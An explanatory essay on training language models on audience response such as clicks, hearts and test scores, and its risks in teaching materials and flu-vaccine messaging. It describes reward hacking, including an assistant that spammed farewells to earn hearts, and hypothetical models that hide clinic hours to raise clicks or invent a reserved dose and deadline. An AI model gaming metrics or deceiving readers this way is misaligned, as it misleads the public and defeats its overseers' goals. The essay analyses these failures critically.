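# Training language models on audience response: metric gaming and manipulation in educational and public health content

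## What it means to train a language model on audience response

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Training such a model on audience response means adjusting it according to what people did after they read something, such as whether they clicked, tapped a heart, bought the product, got the practice question right or booked the appointment. The training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that drew more of the chosen response. Meta has done this with advertisements on Facebook, and its researchers have suggested that the same method could serve learning materials and public awareness campaigns. The method assumes that a response somebody can count is close enough to the result they want. Advertisers can mostly accept that assumption, but teachers and health officials may not be able to.

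### How a model learns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard account of how developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, so that the word that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. The base model can continue almost any passage in a plausible style, but developers have not yet trained it to respond in the ways people want.

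Post-training does that steering, and its simplest form is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of the kind of writing they want, and the model learns to produce more of it. Meta trained its first tool for rewriting ads this way. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) explains that a larger model and, later, human contractors rewrote existing ads following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question", and that Meta's model learned to copy the results. Imitation gives the model no information about how well its examples worked, so it learns their style whether or not they sold anything.

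In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't have to describe good writing or even know what it looks like. But the score has to reflect nearly everything they care about, because training optimizes for little else.

A computer can often check and score an answer in mathematics or programming, but it can't do this for most writing, so developers pay people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Raters can't read every attempt a model makes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on the raters' choices and use it to score the attempts. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in making a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues at Meta applied the same method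 to ads, but trained the reward model on whether Facebook users clicked instead of on paid raters' choices. Each user who sees an ad either clicks or doesn't, so thousands of people in effect rate every text. The researchers call this reinforcement learning with performance feedback (RLPF).

### Paid raters and real audiences

Training a language model on audience response uses what readers do, such as whether they click, without asking them why. Paid raters instead read two texts, follow a set of guidelines and report a judgement.

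Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who worked on Meta's AI assistant, argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. They therefore trained a reward model to predict when a user would tap a heart on a reply. Users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI, and users often leave one as a friendly way to end a chat. Refusals seldom earn one, even when refusing was right, so the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. Hearts were also associated with continued use, which the company valued. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Even so, the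 team kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, both built on annotators' judgements, and warned that the heart reward on its own would mostly capture a positive tone.

Another Meta team took most of its reward from trained annotators and gave user behaviour a supporting role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on AI characters that chat with people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, meaning signs of attention or use such as replies, time spent and return visits. It relied mainly on annotators because it could control the quality of their work, while the behavioural data stayed noisy after heavy filtering. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and annotators' rankings don't reliably reflect accuracy or benefit unless they are asked to consider them.

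The best argument for using behaviour is that guesses about it are often poor. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested this on past experiments by the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. When asked which of two headlines it would click, a small language model picked the winner in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than chance. After training on click records from earlier experiments, the same model picked the winner in 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger commercial model, reached 72.1% when asked. Before training, the small model favoured headlines with a question mark, which drew fewer clicks.

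These guesses came from models, not people, so the experiment doesn't measure how well readers know their own habits. The advantage also shrank outside headlines. For news clicks, asking a model that had the reader's history worked about as well as training one, and for time spent watching videos, no text-based method did much better than chance. Still, click records contain information about clicking that a good guess lacks, though they don't include the reader's later opinion of the article. Jung and An note that readers may dislike click-bait and still click it.

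### From marketing to schools and vaccines

The idea developed in marketing. In *Large Content and Behavior Models* (2023), Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues at the software company Adobe started from a distinction Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver drew in 1949 between three problems of communication: getting the symbols across, getting the meaning across, and getting the receiver to act as the sender wished. They argued that language models had made progress on the second problem but very little on the third, because developers train them on messages without the responses. For instance, a well-known collection of emails from the energy company Enron includes what people wrote but not whether anyone opened the emails.

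The Adobe team put the responses back into the training text as "behavior tokens". The text for a YouTube video listed its scenes, each with a figure for how often viewers replayed it, followed by the video's number of views and proportion of likes. The team drew on more than 40,000 YouTube videos, 168 million company posts from Twitter and a store of marketing emails with their click rates. Their model learned to predict the response from the content and the content from the response. It predicted likes and replays better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which was at least 12 times its size. The team used no reward, and the model learned about behaviour by fitting text, as it had learned everything else.

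A year later, some of the same researchers moved from predicting audience response to increasing it. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million company tweets for pairs in which one account had posted nearly the same message twice within 45 days and one version had drawn many more likes. They found about 1.57 million pairs and trained models to turn the weaker version into the stronger. Small models trained this way outperformed models 13 to 100 times larger on the team's tests. The researchers conclude that laws that target AI systems based on the amount of computing behind them will miss part of the risk. They list countering vaccine hesitancy among the good uses of such models and spreading misinformation among the bad.

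However, a like on a company's tweet means that somebody enjoyed the post, which is weak evidence that it changed what anyone believed or did. The two wordings were also not randomly assigned to audiences, unlike Upworthy's headlines.

In the closing discussion of their July 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues devote one sentence to education and public campaigns, after mentioning email campaigns, product descriptions and customer support. They write that test scores and engagement metrics from online learning platforms could guide the generation of material that adapts to the student. For campaigns on subjects such as vaccination or energy consumption, they suggest that a model could use performance data to rewrite the materials to "better resonate with their intended audience".

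They don't specify which test, how long after the lesson, or what would count as performance for a message about vaccines. They tested the method only on advertising, where advertisers who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had the imitation model. They made the suggestion in passing, not as a plan, but it lists test scores and engagement together as if either would do, and a message can resonate without getting anyone vaccinated.

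### Goal, target outcome and response metric

Even in advertising, clicks are a stand-in for purchases, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They trained on the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times people saw the ad, because purchases are so rare that they make a much noisier signal.

The *goal* is what the people responsible for a model want in the end. The *target outcome* is the measurable result they choose to stand for that goal. The *response metric* is the audience signal used in training. Two invented cases will illustrate the differences. In one, a school system wants a model to write algebra worksheets. In the other, a county health department wants a model to write text messages that encourage residents to get a flu vaccination.

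| Case | Goal | Possible target outcome | Cheap response metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ads | A profitable business for the advertiser | Purchases per view | Clicks per view |
| Algebra worksheets | Students who understand algebra and can still use it years later | Score on an end-of-year exam | Share of practice problems answered correctly on the worksheet |
| Flu messages | Fewer cases of flu in the county | Vaccinations given | Clicks on the booking link |

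A busy team has good reason to train on the last column, because its measures arrive quickly and are easy to link to a particular worksheet or message. Practice scores arrive the same afternoon, one for every student and every worksheet. The exam comes once a year, after each student has worked through dozens of sheets, so nobody can tell which ones helped. A click on a booking link reaches the county within seconds, while the vaccination record may sit with a pharmacy for weeks, and the department has to match it to the message. But these faster measures are less closely related to the goal. A student can get every practice problem right because the problems were easy, and a resident can click the link, look at the available times and leave without booking.

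Training on an easily collected metric tends to widen such gaps, as Goodhart's law predicts. Charles Goodhart, a longtime adviser at the Bank of England, observed in a paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in the volume from a July 1975 conference in Sydney, identifies it as the first reference to the law. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on the auditing of British universities. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth,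 couples would marry and have children without rings. Likewise, practice scores may track understanding across the worksheets teachers have written so far, but stop tracking it once training favours anything that raises the scores, including easier problems.

### Metric gaming and manipulation

This arrangement leads to two kinds of failure that people often confuse. *Metric gaming* means raising the response metric without advancing the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. *Manipulation* means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, rather than by informing or openly persuading them.

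Suppose the county's old flu message gave the clinic's address, its opening hours and an optional booking link. A model trained on clicks drops the address and hours and writes "Free flu shots near you. Tap for times and places." Clicks go up because residents now have to click to learn what the old message told them. The new message is true and doesn't impair anyone's judgement, but no more people get vaccinated. This is metric gaming without manipulation. Something similar happened in practice when Han and colleagues trained their assistant too strongly to earn hearts. It began to produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users tend to leave hearts on goodbyes.

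Now suppose the model writes instead that the clinic has reserved a dose in the resident's name and will give it to someone else after Friday. There is no reserved dose and no deadline. Residents click, book and get the vaccine, and the county has fewer cases of flu that winter. The response metric, the target outcome and the goal have all moved in the right direction, so there has been no metric gaming, but a public body has lied to the people it serves. If the health department checks its clicks against vaccination records, it will catch the message that hid the opening hours, but the message with the invented deadline will look like a success.

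## Choosing the outcome to aim for, and who may choose it

Before anyone trains a model on audience response, someone has to decide what outcome the model should produce. The county health department could aim for more vaccinations, fewer hospital admissions or residents who understand the decision they face. The department can use records to measure how well a message achieves any of these aims, but not to decide which aim to choose.

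### Candidate outcomes and whom they serve

| Case | Possible target outcome | Whom it serves most directly | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Average score on the end-of-year exam | The school system, which reports the figure | Anything the exam doesn't test, and what students forget over the summer |
| Algebra | Share of students who pass | Students near the pass mark | Students far above or far below it |
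| Algebra | Score on a surprise test a year later | Students who will need algebra again | Students who move away, and teachers who need an answer this term |
| Algebra | Enrolment in a further mathematics course | Students who might otherwise drop the subject | Whether they learned any algebra |
| Flu | Vaccinations given | The health department, which has a coverage target | Who received them |
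| Flu | Vaccinations among people at high risk | Older and chronically ill residents | Healthy people who spread the virus |
| Flu | Hospital admissions for flu | Patients and hospitals | Milder illness and lost wages |
| Flu | Share of residents who can state the benefits and risks correctly | Residents, whatever they decide | Whether anyone gets vaccinated |

These outcomes can rank the same texts differently. Suppose one flu message leads to 300 extra vaccinations, mostly among healthy adults under 50, and another leads to 200, mostly among people over 75. A department that counts vaccinations would send the first message, while one that counts hospital admissions would probably send the second, because flu puts far more old people in hospital. Better data would improve both estimates but would not settle the disagreement, because the departments would still have to decide how much one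 person's hospital stay should weigh against several other people's week in bed. The school system has the same problem if one worksheet raises the average score by helping strong students and another gets more weak students past the pass mark.

Teachers and campaign staff usually leave such questions partly unresolved and weigh the outcomes case by case. A team that trains a model can't do this, because the reward is a single number. Someone has to decide how much each outcome counts toward it, even if only by leaving some outcomes out.

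### Cost in place of need

A well-known case from American health care shows how much damage an ordinary-looking target can do. Health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs, who then get extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, comparing risk scores with measures of illness for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

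The software didn't use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, and it did that about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Used as a measure of illness, the cost predictions therefore understated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

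The researchers then used the same data to train models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Even a count of diagnoses isn't a neutral measure of need, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

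This software ranked patients rather than writing text, but the lesson about choosing targets also applies to language models. If the county trains its model on online bookings, it rewards wording that works for residents who have a smartphone, a car and an employer who lets them leave work in the afternoon. A resident who wants the vaccine but can't get to the clinic counts the same as one who ignored the message. Completed homework is a similarly flawed target, because completion partly depends on whether a student has a quiet room to work in.

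### When people's clicks conflict with what they want

Cost was a poor measure of illness because hospitals treated people unequally, but clicks can be a poor measure of what a reader wants even when everyone has the same access. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who kindly refills the bowl of potato chips a guest has emptied, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

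Their mathematical model describes a person going through a stream of posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side, "system 1", which reacts to the item just seen, and a considered side, "system 2", which weighs whether the time is well spent. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered side while its interest lasts.
- *W* is what the person would get from spending that time elsewhere.
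- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still has some interest in continuing.
- *p* is the chance that an item makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next one. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. In the first, the person gets something from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second, the considered side has had enough but the impulsive side keeps going, for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Adding the two phases gives:

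Expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected net value to the person = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The considered side also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the net value would be negative. The following example uses invented numbers, with *W* set at 1.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
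| Holds real interest for longer | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 |
| More compulsive | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |
| More compulsive and more enjoyable | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 3.0 |
| The same, pushed to the longest visits | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of visits sees the same rise from five items to seven in the second and third rows, although people are better off in one case and no better off than if they had stayed away in the other. The last two rows show that content people enjoy can also have some moreishness, up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in both of their examples with rising moreishness, the content that maximises engagement leaves the person with a net value of zero. If the platform pushes any further, the person quits altogether, even though engagement had been rising until then.

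The platform in this model wants to make people happy but goes wrong by assuming that their behaviour shows what they prefer, so a school or a charity could make the same mistake. A school might also find it harder to notice, because the one unmistakable sign of trouble in the model is that people leave, and students can't opt out of their homework.

The model is theoretical. Its numbers aren't based on measurements of real users, and it assumes that items don't change a person's tastes over time. It also treats a person's considered preferences as their real ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of videos, but it is still a judgement about which wishes count. The model doesn't justify the health department overriding a resident who has thought carefully about the flu vaccine and doesn't want it.

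### Who could choose

The *model developer* knows the technology best and sees how it fails across many customers. But it knows little about a particular county, and its idea of good writing may come from very few people. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which developers had typically relied on fewer than 100 paid raters, mostly in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data. Developers also have reasons not to choose the outcome themselves. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow instructions from OpenAI, its customers and users, in that order of authority.

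The platform that delivers the text holds the response data, so it can choose a metric it knows how to measure. Meta, for example, trained its advertising model on clicks. Advertisers could edit or ignore the model's suggestions, and no text ran until they selected it, but they had no say in the outcome the model was trained to produce. Jiang and colleagues note that their training did not account for which suggestions advertisers would accept, and they propose adding this.

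A *school system or health department* has legal duties to the people it serves, and voters or their representatives can question its choice. It is also under pressure to produce good figures. A *funder* can insist on an outcome that takes years to appear, and can compare results across many sites, which a single school can't do. But funders are far from the classroom and tend to want results before the grant ends.

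*Teachers* can see when a student got the right answer by copying the example above it. But they know little about classes other than their own, and their employers may judge them by the same scores. The *audience* has to live with the result, which is the best reason for giving it a say. But residents disagree with one another, some students are too young to judge what they will need, and clicking a link doesn't mean that someone supports a policy of maximising clicks.

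Kirk and colleagues suggest dividing the decision among three levels. Governments would set binding limits, the organisation that provides the model would add its own rules, and each user would adjust the model within them. Kirk and colleagues designed this scheme for personal chatbots, which can differ from user to user, so it only partly fits the flu campaign. Each resident can choose a language and how many reminders to get, but the county still has to pick one aim for everybody. The public body has the best claim to make that choice because people can hold it to account, provided it publishes the target and lets teachers or clinic staff reject texts.

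### Letting affected people set the objective

A few projects have built people's views into the system itself, going beyond consultation. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food to charities. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought donations should be distributed, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each donation, the models ranked the recipients and the system combined the rankings as votes. Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs.

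In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained one language model on the rules that drew wide support and another on rules written by Anthropic's staff. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* mentions an OpenAI pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback. OpenAI is still free to decide what to do with such feedback.

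Combining people's wishes again requires a value judgment. Kirk and colleagues describe a system that learns a separate reward model for each person and then merges the predictions through a "social welfare function", a rule for turning many people's scores into one. Suppose three residents would score one message 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first message has the higher average, but the second would be chosen under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. Participants can vote on which rule to use, but somebody still has to decide how to count the votes.

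None of these projects let people choose a response metric for public messages or teaching materials. The food project comes closest, because its participants were the people its decisions would affect and the system had a narrow task. A county could copy it on a small scale by showing residents pairs of outcomes, such as the ones with 300 and 200 vaccinations described above, and asking which they prefer.

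### Persuasion by a public body

A health department accused of manipulation can reply, as an advertiser can't, that it wants people to be well. Public health ethics gives this defence some support. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use its power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others, and flu is contagious. If Mill's principle can justify compulsion in some epidemics, it can also justify recommending a vaccine, which leaves people free to refuse. The department also can't avoid influencing people. A message that opens with the clinic's hours will have a different effect from one that opens with the risk of pneumonia, whether or not anyone measures the difference. And many residents intend to get the vaccine but forget, so a good reminder helps them do what they had decided to do.

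These points justify telling people true and relevant things effectively, but not inventing a deadline. They also leave unanswered several objections to training a model on residents' reactions, which apply even when every message is true.

One objection is that a resident who gave the county a phone number to book an appointment didn't consent to take part in a long experiment on wording. Defenders can reply that nobody consents individually to a road sign, because elected officials authorise it for everyone. The comparison is imperfect, since a road sign only gives drivers information, while the model also trains on residents' clicks. Clear notice and an easy way to opt out would meet most of this objection with little difficulty.

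Openness is a more demanding test. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. The message "Most people on your street got vaccinated last year" passes if it is true, because the county could explain why it chose those words. The message about a reserved dose that doesn't exist fails, because it works only while people believe it.

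A trained model complicates this, because it may find wording that works for reasons nobody in the department understands. The county can then publish the message and the metric but can't explain why the message works. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, but researchers have tested those drugs for side effects and the patient has agreed to take them. A department that has measured only bookings has neither tested its messages for side effects nor asked readers for their agreement.

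The hardest objection to answer is that people disagree about the aims. Flu vaccination has broad medical support, but Jiang and colleagues also mention campaigns on energy consumption, and someone may reasonably prefer a warm house to using less energy. Official health advice can also change with the government, and the next government could use a model that raises compliance as easily as this one. The usual reply is that elected governments pursue contested aims all the time and voters can remove them. This reply is weaker for persuasion than for road building, because persuasion changes the opinions that voters use to judge the government.

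A good aim can justify using results to choose among true messages, if a public body has set that aim openly and people can refuse. It can't excuse deception, because nearly every agency thinks its aims are good and could use the same excuse.

### Legal limits in late 2026

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban on systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation also has a significant harm requirement.

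Because of the harm requirement, the Act's ban probably doesn't cover the kind of manipulation that a well-meaning health department is most likely to commit. The message about a reserved dose is deceptive and leads people to a decision they might not otherwise have made. But that decision is to get a flu vaccine, which is good for most of them, so a regulator would struggle to show significant harm.

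The Act lists as "high-risk" any AI system intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes steer the learning process. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep records, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. A product that only drafts worksheets for a teacher to choose from probably falls outside this category, but it would probably be included if it also marked the answers and used the marks to pick each student's next worksheet. None of the listed categories covers vaccination messages. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for education. A school buying such a product should check the date in the current text of the Act.

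The Act also requires organisations to disclose when they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Even when the duty applies, organisations don't have to tell readers that the model was trained on other people's clicks.

In the United States, whether an experiment requires consent depends heavily on who runs it. The Common Rule, a set of federal research rules, generally requires ethical review and informed consent for federally funded research on people. It makes exceptions for research on normal educational practices in schools, and a review board can waive consent when the risk is minimal. Companies testing their own products mostly fall outside these rules. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week to see whether the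 users' own posts would change, and treated acceptance of its data policy as consent. The journal that published the results in 2014 also published an expression of concern about how the researchers had obtained consent.

Other laws restrict the data. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses identifiable student records, with exceptions for contractors working under the school's direct control and for some studies meant to improve instruction. A separate law requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Federal health privacy rules let a pharmacy report vaccinations to a public health authority, but that doesn't by itself allow the authority to give the records to a company to train a model. In the EU, vaccination records count as health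 data, which organisations may process only with explicit consent or for another reason listed in the law, such as public health.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about engagement and agency

AI companies have also written their own rules, and some go further than the law. OpenAI announced a revision of the document that describes how its models should behave in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. One of the revised document's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users may ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it predicts they would like to hear it.

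OpenAI's updated Model Spec directly addresses the conflict between impulse and reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the person may have missed, such as that they will probably regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to them. This rules out the most obvious misuse of dividing users into an impulsive and a reflective side, in which a designer claims to speak for someone's better self.

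Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's "red-line principles" haven't changed. In the earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. The commitment applies to every deployment, including those run by customers, and unlike the EU's ban, it doesn't require proof of significant harm.

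Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. The test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse the reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve their own skills needs a different kind of help. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return for "real positive value" and not out of compulsion.

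These passages protect the person who is talking to the model. In a tutoring app, that person is the student, so a tutor built on Claude that kept students tapping without teaching them would go against Anthropic's stated intentions. In the flu campaign, a county employee gives Claude instructions, and the residents only receive the finished text. Anthropic says that its honesty rules cover Claude's own sincere assertions and don't determine whether Claude should help with somebody else's persuasion. That question falls under the constitution's guidance on avoiding harm, which calls for weighing harms against benefits. Claude would then have to judge whether to write a false deadline that gets people vaccinated, though Anthropic does tell it to avoid producing deceptive text.

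Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. An essay in Lawfare adds that Claude is a corporate product tuned under commercial constraints, even though its makers write a lot about its character. Anthropic also notes that its constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A county that downloads a freely available model from another developer and trains it on clicks has not agreed to follow either company's rules.

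## Measuring what students have learned

Test scores are the obvious outcome to train on for the algebra worksheets, because schools already collect them and nearly everyone would agree that a student who can solve the equations knows more algebra than one who can't. But a test covers only part of the subject, and scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with learning.

### What a test leaves out

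An hour-long test can't cover a year of algebra, so test writers choose a sample of questions and use the score to estimate how the student would do on the rest of the material, much as a pollster estimates an election result from a thousand voters. If a teacher knew which questions would be on the test, preparing students for only those questions could raise their scores even if they hadn't learned the rest.

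Suppose an algebra course teaches ten equally important skills, and the end-of-year exam tests the same four every year. Students start with 60% mastery of every skill, so an average exam score of 60% is a fair measure of how much of the course they know. The school then trains its model on exam scores, and the worksheets shift toward the four tested skills. Mastery of those rises to 80%, while mastery of the other six falls to 50% because students practice them less.

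Change in exam score = 80 − 60 = 20 points

Change in mastery of the whole course = (4 × 20 − 6 × 10) ÷ 10 = 2 points

Nobody has cheated, and every worksheet teaches real algebra. If mastery of the untested skills had fallen by 14 points instead of 10, the exam score would still have risen by 20 points, but students would know slightly less algebra than before.

An exam that drew four skills at random each year would, on average, show the true gain of 2 points. A single year's result could range from a 20-point gain to a 10-point loss, depending on the draw, but the school could reduce this variation by giving different students different versions. Random draws would also remove the reason for the worksheets to drift, since any skill might be tested.

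Practice scores are even easier to inflate than exam scores, because the model writes the questions.

### Schools under pressure to raise scores

Schools had this problem long before language models. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. He thought achievement tests were useful indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value when teachers aimed at the scores. In one of his examples, a company in Texarkana that was paid according to students' test gains had taught them questions from the test.

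Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues measured the problem in a large urban school district that put heavy pressure on schools to raise scores (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, 1991). When the district replaced its old commercial test with a new one, average third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year's progress, then returned to the old level over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of students, who scored about half a school year below the district's last results on it. Students had become better at whichever test the district was using, so most of the recovery on the new test was what researchers call score inflation rather than a gain in mathematics.

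Koretz and Sheila Barron found a larger gap in Kentucky, which paid schools for gains on a state test. Their 1998 study compared those gains with Kentucky's results on a national test that had no consequences for schools. They expressed both in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the spread of scores. A student who starts in the middle and gains one SD overtakes about a third of all students. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.61 SD on the state test and 0.17 SD on the national one. In reading, fourth-graders gained 0.76 SD on the state test in two years and nothing on the national one. Some difference is legitimate, since a state may want to teach things that a national test leaves out. But Kentucky had modelled its test partly on the national one, so differences in content can hardly explain most of the gap.

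*Rotten Apples* (2003), by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on tests in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago elementary school classrooms each year between 1993 and 2000. It looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained odd patterns, such as the same run of answers from many students. Cheating grew in low-scoring classrooms after 1996, when Chicago began holding back students who failed and putting weak schools on probation. In 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, with outsiders in charge of the answer sheets. The suspected classes' scores fell by more than a grade level on average, while classes with large gains but normal answer sheets kept their gains.

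Most Chicago teachers didn't cheat, presumably because they thought it was wrong or feared getting caught. Many teachers also cover untested material because they consider it important. A reward based only on test scores neither penalizes cheating nor gives credit for teaching untested material, and the simplest way to raise practice scores is to give students the answers.

### Two AI tutors in a Turkish high school

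The best evidence on what happens then comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. The researchers studied nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school during four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems, then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

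The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups, which differed only during practice. One group had notes and textbooks. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short instruction to act as a tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the instructions told the model to give hints rather than the answer.

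| Group | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% (48% higher) | 26.7% (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% (127% higher) | 31.7% (no detectable difference) |

Both tutors greatly improved students' practice scores, but GPT Base lowered their exam scores and GPT Tutor made no difference to them. Students' own opinions were also a poor guide to how much they had learned. Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

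The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers repeatedly asked it this question, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. They considered whether its errors had misled students, but concluded that the main problem was students relying on it instead of working out the answers themselves. Practice counted toward students' grades, so they had good reason to collect answers.

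Practice scores correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but largely because GPT-4 was bad at the mathematics. In a problem-by-problem analysis, Bastani and colleagues estimated that on problems GPT Base always got right, it raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, about as much as GPT Tutor's 34. Current models seldom get such problems wrong, so if a school trained one on practice scores, the scores would probably not penalise it for handing out answers.

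The exam in this experiment followed the practice within the same session, so it measured whether students could work alone minutes later. People often cite the experiment as evidence on long-term learning, but nobody knows how the three groups would have compared the next month.

Unrestricted help doesn't always harm learning, either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students study a textbook passage for an exam that rewarded good performance. Some could also use an AI tutor, either without restriction or only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores on an immediate, unaided test by 0.23 SD, mainly because of the students with unrestricted access. The students in this study were older than the ones in Turkey and had less reason to collect answers they couldn't use in the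 exam.

### Three larger trials in 2026

Researchers published three larger randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026. One found a substantial gain, one a small gain and one a loss.

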